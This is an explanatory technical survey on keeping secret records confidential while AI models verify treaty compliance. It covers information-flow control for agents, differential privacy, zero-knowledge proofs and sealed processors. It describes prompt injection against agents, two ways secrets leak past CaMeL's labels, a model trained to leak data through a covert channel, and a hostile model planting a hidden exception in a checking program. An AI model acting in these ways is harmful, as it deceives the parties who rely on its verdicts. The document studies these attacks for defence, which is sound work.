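Information flow control usually means using labels to restrict where data can go, without judging its wording, though Duddu and He also call their monitor and paraphraser an information flow control module. A program outside the model attaches a label to each piece of data, showing who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces gets a label at least as strict as each of their labels. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. Before the system sends data anywhere, the program checks that everyone at the destination is allowed to read it.

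The strongest guarantee of this kind is noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs never changes anything an outsider can observe. If a program makes random choices, each possible observation must have the same probability whatever the secrets are. This is like the same-answer rule with ε set to 0, but it applies to every pair of records, including pairs with different correct answers. A noninterfering inspector would therefore have to report on a site in violation exactly as it would on a compliant one, which would make its verdict useless.

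Every inspection therefore needs a declassification, which deliberately releases something computed from secret data, according to rules. Information-flow control can then ensure that nothing else gets out.

### What the rules prove about AI agents

Most recent work on these rules concerns AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email. The main threat is prompt injection through the documents an agent reads. CaMeL (Debenedetti and others, 2025) defends against this by dividing the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted documents but has no tools and can only return values to the program. An interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags before each tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*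 (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests.

CaMeL has no proof of noninterference, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways for secrets to get past its labels. In the first, a program leaks a secret by skipping a step. Suppose a public variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "not rich" only if a bank balance is low. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so if the balance is high, the label stays public and the program can email the word "rich" to an attacker.

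The second leak comes from a retry loop that runs outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Whether the rules block an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. An attacker who can retry with different tests can extract the whole secret, much as B found A's size with four questions.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proves that the rules in Microsoft's system, Fides, can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly into a public output. An outsider might still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order. The researchers rejected noninterference, a stricter property, because it would essentially forbid an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after reading something secret. The proof treats the model as deterministic and doesn't cover timing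 or the length of network messages. In tests with suitable rules, Fides stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark.

Since any part of the context can affect a model's answer, Fides gives the answer the combined label of everything in the context. Under this rule, an inspector that has read one secret log cannot write anything public afterwards. Fides reduces the problem by storing secret data in variables that the main model can pass to tools without reading them. If the main model needs a fact from a variable, a separate model without tools reads the variable and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as true or false.

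Garby and colleagues proved a stronger result for LLMbda, a small programming language for building agents. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label, and a program can start a fresh conversation to keep data apart. The result is a form of noninterference that holds for all programs in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof-checking program Lean verified the proof, which covers the same interpreter that calls the model. The guarantee allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes, so each run may still leak a little. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It was about as useful as CaMeL with CaMeL's rules switched off. Switching those rules on halved CaMeL's usefulness.

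Such a proof would be valuable for the parts of A's records that the inspector doesn't need. If a fresh conversation contains only the training logs, the verdict can't depend on sales figures or medical certificates stored elsewhere, so ε is exactly 0 for those files, whatever the model does. However, someone has to decide which files the inspector may skip. If A can exclude a file by labelling it as defence work, A can hide a violation there.

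### What happens when the verdict leaves

According to *Agent libOS* (2026), a paper on another system for controlling agents, researchers classify declassification rules by what information a system releases, who may release it, where and when. For the treaty limit, the rule might let the program that both sides have checked send one of two phrases over the agreed connection to B, once per inspection.

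If F is an exact calculation, the rule can allow the system to release only F(x), and the parties can check that the program computes F. With an AI inspector, the system releases M(x), the model's answer. A rule that allows only "within the limit" or "over it" doesn't prevent the model from basing its choice on defence work.

The fixed formats in Fides limit the amount of information that gets through, but not its content. The label on a value includes its type, so a rule can block free text but allow a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit. Counting the possible outputs gives the same limit. Garby and colleagues point out that when such a value gets through, nobody can tell from that run whether it was the intended answer or a leak. In Microsoft's own tests, Costa and colleagues left the option to allow such values off.

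*GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled word in the context influenced each word of the output. It then evaluates a language model as the declassifier, which uses these scores and other evidence to allow or deny the release. The parties would then have to trust a second model's judgement. In *Agent libOS*, by contrast, a model's judgement can block a release or send it for further review, but it can't authorise one. Each authorisation covers one exact message to one recipient and expires after use. The paper does not claim noninterference, and it notes that the system can't control what a recipient does with the message.

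### Adding noise to a verdict

Differential privacy limits leakage by making outputs partly random. It was designed for statistics about many people, where the noise can hide each person's contribution without changing the overall result much. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

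If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of any output by at most about 11%, because e^0.1 is about 1.11. A positive δ lets the probability exceed this limit by up to δ. Researchers call ε the privacy budget because its values add up over repeated releases. It limits the ratio between probabilities, unlike the ε in the same-answer rule, which limits the difference between them.

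In an inspection, the simplest way to apply the definition is to treat everything about A's site as one record. The output must then have similar probabilities for any two possible sites, including one within the limit and one over it. Suppose the verdict is correct with probability p at both. The verdict "over it" then has probability p at the site in violation and 1 − p at the compliant site, so with δ = 0 the definition requires

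p ≤ e^ε (1 − p), and therefore p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, the verdict can be correct at most 73% of the time. The inspector can reach this maximum by finding the right answer and reversing it with probability 27%, a method called randomised response. The last column of the table assumes that a quarter of sites are over the limit, as in the running example.

| ε | Chance that a verdict is correct | Chance that a site reported as "over it" really is |
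|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% |

At ε = 1, a site with an unfavourable verdict is still slightly more likely to be compliant than not. The majority verdict from 11 independent repeated inspections would be correct about 95% of the time, but would use a total budget of 11. A single verdict at ε = 3 is just as accurate. Because compliance is itself a fact about A's record, the noise hides what B is entitled to know.

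The parties could use noise to hide any single log instead of the whole site. This would suit a question about the total over thousands of logs, where one log makes little difference. But if a single log could prove a violation, noise that hid that log would also hide the violation.

### Noise among sites with the same answer

A better approach might be to apply the privacy condition only to pairs of sites with the same correct answer. Statisticians have studied a similar problem with census data, where the law may require some figures, such as a total population, to be published exactly. They call these figures invariants. In *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (2020), every randomised output has to agree with the required figures. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) applies the privacy condition only to datasets with the same invariants and proves that the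 exact figures can then be released without using any of the privacy budget. If the correct verdict were an invariant, B could receive it without error, and the noise would only have to hide the other facts about A.

However, *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) warns that the exact figures can themselves reveal private facts. A correct verdict also still narrows down A's size.

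The larger difficulty is that an AI inspector may not know the correct verdict, whereas a census office can count people. The inspector has only the model's answer, and it can't limit the noise to wrong answers.

The defence example shows how much noise would be necessary. Without noise, the chance of a false alarm is 10% at compliant sites with defence work and zero at the others, so the ratio of probabilities is infinite and no finite ε describes it. Suppose the system reverses every verdict with probability r. A compliant site without defence work then gets "over it" with probability r, and one with defence work gets it with probability

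0.1(1 − r) + 0.9r = 0.1 + 0.8r.

For ε = 1, the second probability may be at most e times the first, which requires r to be at least 5.2%.

| | No noise | 5.2% of verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| "Over it" at a compliant site without defence work | 0% | 5.2% |
| "Over it" at a compliant site with defence work | 10% | 14.2% |
| "Over it" at a site in violation | 100% | 94.8% |
| Chance of defence work after a cleared false alarm | 100% | 73% |

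The system now catches about 95% of violations, compared with 73% when the noise has to hide the whole record at the same ε. A false alarm no longer proves that a site does defence work. But the difference in false-alarm rates between the two kinds of compliant site has only fallen from 10 percentage points to 9, so B could still detect it over many inspections. For ε = 0.1, the system would have to reverse about a third of all verdicts.

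The parties also have to know how badly the model can err before they can choose r. If it always returns "over the limit" for one compliant site and "within the limit" for another, they need to reverse 27% of verdicts to reach ε = 1, just as when they hide the whole record. Nobody can test a language model on every pair of sites, so a guarantee that covers every pair has to allow for this worst case. Adding noise to hide differences among sites with the same correct answer therefore avoids most of the loss only if the parties already have a reliable limit on the model's errors.

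### Withholding answers at random

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to limit leakage from any model by sometimes withholding its answer. They were concerned with public chatbots that might help someone learn dangerous facts, but the mathematics also applies to secrets in a context. They start with a forbidden question and measure how much more confident an adversary becomes in the forbidden answers. If h is a possible record of the adversary's conversation with the model, the expected leakage is

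Σ p(h) Σ p(a | h) log₂ [p(a | h) / p(a)]

where p(a) is the adversary's initial belief in answer a and p(a | h) is its belief after the conversation. The first sum runs over all possible conversations, and the second runs only over the forbidden answers. A system achieves information censorship if this quantity stays below an agreed limit ε, whatever the adversary asks within a fixed number of questions, and for every initial belief on an agreed list.

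Their mechanism releases the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe message, such as a blank. The choice doesn't depend on the secret, so the blank reveals nothing. They set

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one uncensored answer)

or t = 1 if the result is larger than 1. If an uncensored answer could leak up to 1 bit and the parties allow 0.1 bits, B receives an answer 10% of the time.

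Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's usefulness falls in the same proportion if a blank is worth nothing to an honest user, so the expected value of a reply is exactly t times what it was before. They also prove that under any mechanism that achieves information censorship, an honest user can gain much more than ε only if what they want to learn differs from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answers make an adversary more confident in something permitted.

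In an inspection, B is both the honest user and the adversary. Unlike excess leakage, this measure doesn't subtract what B was entitled to learn. If B is forbidden to learn A's exact size, setting ε below 1 bit may therefore mean withholding correct verdicts.

Nobody knows the largest expected leakage from a written report, but the number of possible reports gives an upper bound. A 500-token report can carry about 8,300 bits, so using this bound to keep the expected leakage to 1 bit would mean releasing only about one report in 8,300. That report would still contain everything the model had written, because the limit applies to the average across all reports.

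### Noise in written reports

Noise in the writing process can also limit what a report reveals. At each step, a language model scores every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities, from which the next token can be drawn at random. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) uses this randomness to protect sensitive documents. For each token, it runs the model once without any of the documents and once with each document separately. It limits how far a document may move any score from its value in the run without documents, averages the results, and draws the next token at random from the resulting probabilities.

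For a text of T tokens based on B documents, the privacy loss is

ρ = TC² / (2B²τ²)

where C is the largest change in a score that the method allows and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice of token is. The number ρ is a relative of ε that is easier to add up. The loss grows in proportion to the length of the text, but it falls quickly as the number of documents rises, because each document then has less influence.

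The researchers tested the method on hospital discharge notes by having a small model write artificial notes that resembled the real ones. They scored the resemblance with a standard measure where 100% is best. Notes written without any real documents scored 68.6%.

| Documents per artificial note | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| 31 | 69.2% | 75.0% |

At ε = 1, the real documents made almost no difference. At ε = 10, they helped, but one patient's note could make some outputs thousands of times more likely (e^10 is about 22,000). The average leakage is much smaller than this suggests, at most about 14 bits about any one document, whereas unrestricted text of the same length could carry thousands of bits.

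An inspection report differs because it is about one site. Suppose the inspector treats A's records as a single document and writes 500 tokens with τ = 1 and ρ = 1, which corresponds to an ε of about 8 when δ is one in a million. The formula gives C = √(2/500), or about 0.063. Reading A's records could change the odds between any two possible next words by at most about 13%. If the model were equally likely to write "within" or "over" without the records, it would choose the right word only about 53% of the time with them. The report would therefore contain little that the model couldn't have written without seeing the site.

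Other methods protect only the sensitive parts of a document. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on the text with and without the sensitive words. It then mixes the two sets of next-token probabilities, giving the version with the secrets as much weight as the privacy limit allows. At ε = 0, the output depends only on the version without secrets. The method also replaces each missing passage with the same number of blank tokens, so that the passage's length reveals nothing. The limit holds even if an attacker chooses the question and already knows the rest of the document.

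This comes closer to what an inspector needs, since A could mark its training method as sensitive and leave the inspector free to discuss the rest. But the guarantee holds only if a tagging program has found every sensitive word and one group of secrets doesn't reveal another. The approach has the same weakness as the list in the Trusted Model Environment, and it can't hide the size of a run without making the verdict unreliable.

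Some researchers report a small ε for each word, which can be misleading for a long text because the values add up. *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) gives the totals for whole documents. With ε between 0.1 and 1 per word, the total was 3 to 30 for literary extracts averaging 30 words, and 57.5 to 575 for news articles averaging 575 words. A total of 575 allows one output to be about 10²⁵⁰ times more likely for one document than for another, so the formal guarantee gives almost no protection.

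The records of a large training run would be far longer than a news article. According to *DP-MIND* (2026), existing methods have not systematically solved the problems of cost and quality for contexts of a million tokens or more.

The parties can avoid adding noise to the explanation by releasing the verdict first and having a model write the explanation from the verdict alone. The explanation would then leak nothing more than the verdict does, but it couldn't contain any evidence from A's site.

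## Combining AI judgement with cryptography

Filters and noise change an answer after the AI model has read the secret records. Cryptography and secure hardware can instead protect the step in which the model reads the records, or reduce the model's job to something a simple program can check. The table compares four designs, in which A holds the records and B receives the verdict.

| Design | What B can be sure of | Cost | What the parties have to trust |
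|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model under cryptography | The agreed model gave this verdict | From about 40 to about 10,000 times the ordinary computation | Mathematical assumptions and the model's judgement |
| Whole model in a TEE | The same, if nobody has broken the chip | Less than 10% extra | The chip maker, whoever can touch the machine, and the model's judgement |
| AI-written program under cryptography | The agreed program gave this verdict | Small for arithmetic on logs | Mathematical assumptions and their own reading of the program |
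| AI-found evidence with a zero-knowledge proof | Evidence that meets the agreed standard exists | Depends on the standard | Mathematical assumptions, and the AI's thoroughness if it finds nothing |

In every design, A first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its records, and something else has to link those records to the real machines.

### Running the whole model in secret

If the parties run an entire language model under MPC, the model is the agreed function. B learns exactly what the model outputs, but the security proof doesn't cover whether that output is right or how much it reveals about A.

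A language model mostly multiplies numbers by its internal values, called parameters, and adds up the results. Computers that hold secret shares can do this fairly efficiently, much as the three developers added up their chips. The model also has to compare numbers, divide them and calculate exponentials, which requires the computers to keep exchanging messages. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that the multiplications take most of the time in ordinary use, whereas the other steps take most of the time under cryptography.

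PUMA, the first such system to run a 7-billion-parameter model, took about five minutes to generate each token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). It used three computers and relied on all of them following the protocol. In tests for *Comet* (2025), two models of about the same size took over an hour to generate 16 tokens, with more than 90% of that time spent on communication.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a faster method for two computers. It hides each secret number by adding a random mask and keeping only the remainder, so both computers can handle the masked number openly. Each mask is safe for only one number. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, a mask of 71 turns 20 into 91 and 35 into 6. Anyone who sees both results can subtract 91 from 6 and learn that the secrets differ by 15. Every run therefore uses up a large supply of new masks and keys. GPT-Neo,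 a small and fairly old model, processed 128 tokens in 5.1 seconds but needed about 66 gigabytes of keys prepared in advance. Another small model took 3 seconds with the computers side by side and an estimated 23 seconds over a long-distance network.

The method is secure only if the two computers don't pool their secrets. A and B could run one each, since rivals have good reason not to collude. The method also assumes that both follow the protocol and that a trusted dealer prepares the masks. A dealer who kept a copy of the masks and saw the masked numbers could recover A's records. The parties would need another protocol to do without a dealer.

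Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. A could encrypt its records and send them to B, who would run the model on them and return an encrypted verdict for A to decrypt. Since only A has the key, A would also have to prove that it reported the verdict honestly. The encryption scheme in the systems below supports only addition and multiplication, so designers have to approximate every other step using those two.

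*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366 seconds to process 128 tokens, or about 100 words, with an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to 85 seconds on one GPU of a different type and 22 seconds on eight. At that rate, eight GPUs would take about two days to read a million tokens of logs in 128-token pieces.

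Das and colleagues examined 62 systems for running models under MPC or homomorphic encryption. The largest model in any of them had 13 billion parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. They project that a model with about 70 billion parameters would need minutes to hours per token. They found that researchers had measured different models, networks and stages of the work, so only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable, and all of these speeds are rough guides.

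### Proving that the agreed model ran

In the running example only A has secrets, so A doesn't need to hide its records from the computer that runs the model. A can run the inspector on its own machines at normal speed and then give B a zero-knowledge proof that A knows records matching its commitment, and that the agreed model outputs "within the limit" when given those records and the agreed prompt.

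Proofs of this kind have improved quickly. In tests for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters, though each token uses only about 16 billion. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) gives FlashProve's time for a single proof, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes FlashProve in more detail alongside Solberg's own system.

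| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| What the proof covers | One run | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 4,096 tokens |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds | 59 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Time to check | 2 seconds | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Size of proof | 0.2 MB | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Zero-knowledge | Yes | Yes | No |

FlashProve works faster in batches. With 24 prompts at once, it proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, so a million tokens of logs would take about two and a half hours. FlashProve would suit a one-word verdict on each piece of the logs, because by default it proves only the next token after the prompt. But a model that processes 1,024 tokens at a time can't detect that several small jobs in different pieces are one large job. Sable can prove 16,384 tokens together in 398 seconds, so the same million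 tokens would take about 6.7 hours.

Neither system is ready for inspections. Anthropic designed FlashProve for customers who know the prompt but mustn't learn the model's parameters, whereas an inspection has to hide the records in the prompt. Each Sable proof reveals some information about the model's internal calculations, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model's parameters. He intends to add a zero-knowledge layer, which would require more computation.

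A proof also requires exact arithmetic. Language models normally use rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. If this changes one token, every later token may change too. Sable therefore proves the run of an integer-only version of the model. Its proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime just below 2³¹. Two different numbers can be equal in modular arithmetic, as 67 and 167 are modulo 100, so a dishonest prover could pass off a false calculation. Solberg prevents this by proving that the numbers in each step are too small to wrap around.

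The integer version's most likely token matched that of the original 32-billion-parameter model 86.3% of the time. For two newer models, the integer versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A and B would have to test the integer version itself, because that is the version the proof covers.

Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 2⁻¹⁰³, far lower than any error rate the parties could establish by testing a model's behaviour. But the proof shows only that the agreed model gave the verdict. If the inspector raises a false alarm at size 12, A's proof of that verdict is still valid, and the alarm still leaks the size.

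The parties must also control the model's random choices. Suppose A is over the limit, but the inspector would pass it 20% of the time. If A could choose the random seed, it could try 20 seeds privately and have a 99% chance of finding one that gave "within the limit". It could then prove that run without disclosing the others. Sable derives the seed from a random number that the user supplies, so B could choose the number after A had committed to its records. The parties could instead always take the model's most likely answer, but A could then test different sets of records before committing to one.

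Merbaum and colleagues offer a way to check a run with much less computation. The server does the large multiplications, while the user repeats the remaining steps and checks a random sample of specially encoded results. An ordinary laptop can receive 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. B can't use this method directly because the person checking has to know what the model read.

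A and B could apply the same proof to a much looser question, such as "is this site hiding a dangerous project?" The agreed model would read the committed documents and answer yes or no, and A would prove to B that the answer came from that model and those documents. The proof wouldn't show that the model had judged the documents correctly, that A had committed every relevant document, or that A hadn't planted text to mislead the model.

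### Sealed processors

A TEE can give B much the same assurance with far less slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4% to 8% less text per second in secure mode, and that the loss shrank with longer inputs. By comparison, making a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model without one.

The assurance comes from attestation. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, describe a complete system that uses it. In an inspection, the steps would be:

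1. The TEE starts the agreed program, which creates a public key for encrypting messages to it and a private key that never leaves the TEE.
2. A sends the TEE a new random number.
3. The chip signs a statement containing a hash of the program, A's random number and a fingerprint of the program's public key.
4. A checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and confirms that the hash is the one it agreed on with B.
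5. A encrypts its records with the program's public key. The program decrypts them, runs the model and signs the verdict, and B makes the same checks before accepting it.

Without the fingerprint in the statement, whoever ran the machine could forward a genuine attestation with a different public key and then decrypt A's records.

Attestation shows only which program is running, so the parties must still decide whether to trust that program. They must also trust whoever signs the attestation. Breckenridge and colleagues ran their prototype on Google's cloud service, where the signer is Google rather than the chip maker.

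Researchers have found many ways to attack TEEs. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, attackers have learned secrets by counting the instructions a processor runs. Some memory encryption turns the same data into the same encrypted text every time, so an observer can recognise repeats. Other attacks have forged attestations on AMD chips or given a machine's operator access to memory that Intel chips were supposed to protect.

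Physical attacks are the most serious problem for rival states. Researchers have extracted a chip's attestation key by connecting a device between the processor and its memory. Anyone with this key can sign a false statement about any program, and the checks in steps 4 and 5 will succeed. Chip makers do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore assume that the machine is in a reputable company's data centre, where no attacker can touch it.

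A treaty inspection may have no such place. If the machine is at A's site, A could use an extracted key to pass off a program that always reports "within the limit" as the agreed one. If it is at B's site, B could use a key to vouch for the agreed program while running another that copies A's records. A key from any genuine chip would be enough for either deception, unless the parties accepted attestations only from particular chips that both had guarded since manufacture.

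### An inspector for everyday claims

Breckenridge and colleagues built πCreds, a system that lets people prove claims based on private documents. For example, a person's purchases over several years might show that she knows a lot about espresso machines. In another example, similar to the regulator's question about passwords, a bill-payment company wants to show customers, without publishing its code, that its software deletes their card numbers.

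A program in the TEE logs in to the user's bank, shop or other online service and downloads the records itself, so the user can't alter them on the way. A language model reads them with a fixed prompt, and the TEE signs the model's conclusion as a credential that anyone can check. The prototype works with financial, health, email and code records.

Breckenridge and colleagues proved the protocol secure in Canetti's framework, which covers protocols that run alongside others. Their ideal functionality releases the model's output and other information, including the source of the records, the length of the request and the user's public key. The proof therefore treats everything in the output as permitted, and they separately studied what the output might reveal.

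They examined two attacks on a credential that scores a person's expertise from real Amazon purchases. In one, the user buys things to raise the score. The records are genuine, so the user has to spend money, but a modest budget still changed the score noticeably. A could do something similar by running harmless jobs to make its logs look more ordinary. In the other attack, the model's supplier trains it to reveal an embarrassing purchase through small variations in otherwise valid answers. A rule about which outputs were valid greatly limited this covert channel, though the researchers expect more detailed credentials to be more vulnerable. They also warn that other attacks could be stronger than theirs.

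### Data centres that both sides verify

Some designs for mutually verified data centres avoid relying on one chip maker. Cankaya's, for example, requires three separate sets of computers to agree on each result, so a false verdict gets out only if all three produce it. A's records are less well protected, because each set can read them in full and a single hostile set could try to leak them. The parties must rely on the sealed building, one-way connections and fixed output format to prevent this. MPC instead gives each computer only shares of the records, which reveal nothing on their own.

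Running the model three times takes far less computing than proving a run with Sable, but the parties also have to inspect and guard the building. An integer version of the model would prevent rounding from giving different results on different makes of chip, and the parties could use it without producing proofs if they accepted the loss of accuracy.

### A program that both sides can read

An AI model can also help without reading any secrets. A and B can give it the treaty, a description of A's log format and some invented records, and ask it to write a checking program. Once both have read and approved the program, they can run it under MPC or use it in a zero-knowledge proof. Shumailov and colleagues similarly suggest having a model write the circuit for the parts of a task that cryptography can handle.

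An early argument for this approach came from a graph-colouring test in which Gemini 1.5 Flash got only 35% of the answers right. The test used 1,000 random graphs with 5 to 25 points, and the prompt told the model not to write code. The model rarely answered that a colouring was valid, but when it did, it was right 83% of the time, which the researchers considered relatively precise. However, the published percentages imply that about 73% of the colourings were valid, so a program that always answered "valid" would have been right that often.

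The prompt may also have misled the model. Its instructions numbered the colours from 1 to 3, but its example numbered them from 0 to 2, so the model might have rejected valid colourings for using colour 0. Shumailov and colleagues found that the model wrote correct checking code more often than it gave correct answers, although they don't say how often.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old, and current models can routinely write a program this simple. The program only has to reject the colouring if any edge has the same colour at both ends. Even if current models also answered the question perfectly, the program would still have an advantage, because A and B can read it and work out what it will do with any graph.

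The program is also much smaller than a language model. If each colour is stored as two bits, three logic gates can test whether the colours at the ends of an edge differ. A graph with 20 edges needs 60 of these gates, 19 more to combine the results, and one per point to rule out a fourth colour. An 8-billion-parameter model does about 8 billion multiplications for every token it reads, and each multiplication requires many gates.

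For the treaty limit, the program could read a list of A's training jobs and check whether the largest is above 12. If A's three largest jobs have sizes 7, 4 and 3, the program reports "within the limit". But the second job may have started from the model the first job saved, and the third from the model the second saved. B could insist on a rule that adds linked jobs together, and the program would then find one run of size 14 and report "over the limit".

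This rule still takes little computation to run. If each log entry contains a 256-bit hash of the model the job started from and another of the model it saved, the program can find the links by comparing hashes. All the comparisons among 1,000 jobs would take about 250 million gates. A might try to hide a link by slightly changing a saved model before using it again, so that the hashes no longer match. Before agreeing on the rules, the parties could ask an AI to look for loopholes like this one, without giving it any of A's records.

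Once both sides adopt the program as F, it has no excess leakage, and they can calculate what its verdicts reveal before A supplies any data. The program may still differ from what the treaty's drafters meant. A hostile model might also add a hidden exception, such as ignoring jobs with a particular name. Each side could have its own model write a version of the program. They could then run both versions on many invented logs and read the code closely wherever the verdicts differ.

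The model must write the program before it sees A's real records, because the program's text is an output that B will read. A special rule for jobs interrupted by cooling failures would reveal to B that A had a cooling problem.

No program can fully determine whether a site is hiding a dangerous project. The parties can agree on signs of one, such as chips that run without appearing in any declared job, more power use than the declared work should need, or the purchase of certain equipment. A program can check each sign exactly, but the results would answer a narrower question than the parties' original one. Secret defence work might also use undeclared chips, so a positive result could reveal that work even if it was unrelated to a dangerous project. A would also know all the rules and could disguise a dangerous project as a declared job.

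### Evidence that meets a fixed standard

Checking evidence is often much easier than finding it. An AI can search a large set of secret records, and a small program can then check what the AI found. A zero-knowledge proof can convince B that the check succeeded without showing B the evidence.

The evidence has to come from the committed records. A can commit to 1,024 logs with a Merkle tree, by hashing each log and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. Ten hashes are enough to show that a particular log belongs to the tree, and in a zero-knowledge proof B doesn't see the log or those hashes.

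Suppose the AI finds the linked jobs of sizes 7, 4 and 3. It could help prove a statement such as "these logs contain linked jobs with a total size above 12". B would learn that A had broken the limit but not which logs contain the linked jobs. The proof therefore wouldn't reveal that the earlier logs were clean, whereas naming log 40 might. A has no reason to prove its own violation, so the search and the proof would have to run in a TEE or in an environment that both sides control.

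A can run the search itself when it wants to prove compliance. Suppose A has 1,000 chips, or 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its AI reads a million untidy log lines and sorts them into jobs. The checking program then confirms that the jobs account for at least 98% of the chip-hours, that they count no chip-hour twice, and that no group of linked jobs exceeds the limit. At most 14,400 chip-hours remain unexplained, equivalent to 20 chips running all month. If the logs and the number of chips are genuine, B knows that an undeclared project could have used no more than that.

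Nobody has to trust the AI that does the sorting, because incorrect sorting can't make a false statement pass the check. A can also retry as often as it likes, since retries only help it find valid evidence. If A instead had to prove that it ran a whole model, it could retry until the model gave a wrong but favourable verdict.

A failed search proves nothing, but it can leak information. For example, secret defence work might leave logs that the AI can't sort without breaking a rule. If A then misses the deadline for its proof, B may guess the reason. A can reduce this risk by having people finish the sorting.

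Evidence of a dangerous project may be harder to check. For example, no simple program could recognise every email asking staff to keep a training run out of the official records. The parties could use a second AI model as the standard and prove that it judged a committed extract to be evidence of concealment. Only the model's judgement of the extract would need a proof, so most of the search could run at normal speed. For a 4,096-token extract, Solberg's system would produce the proof in about a minute and a half for 6.4 cents, not including the cost of making it zero-knowledge.

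This brings back the problems of relying on a model's judgement. The email might be a joke, or someone might have written it to fool the second model. If the search finds no such email, B still can't rule out a hidden project. B could also ask A for the proof about chip-hours, which would at least limit how large that project could be.
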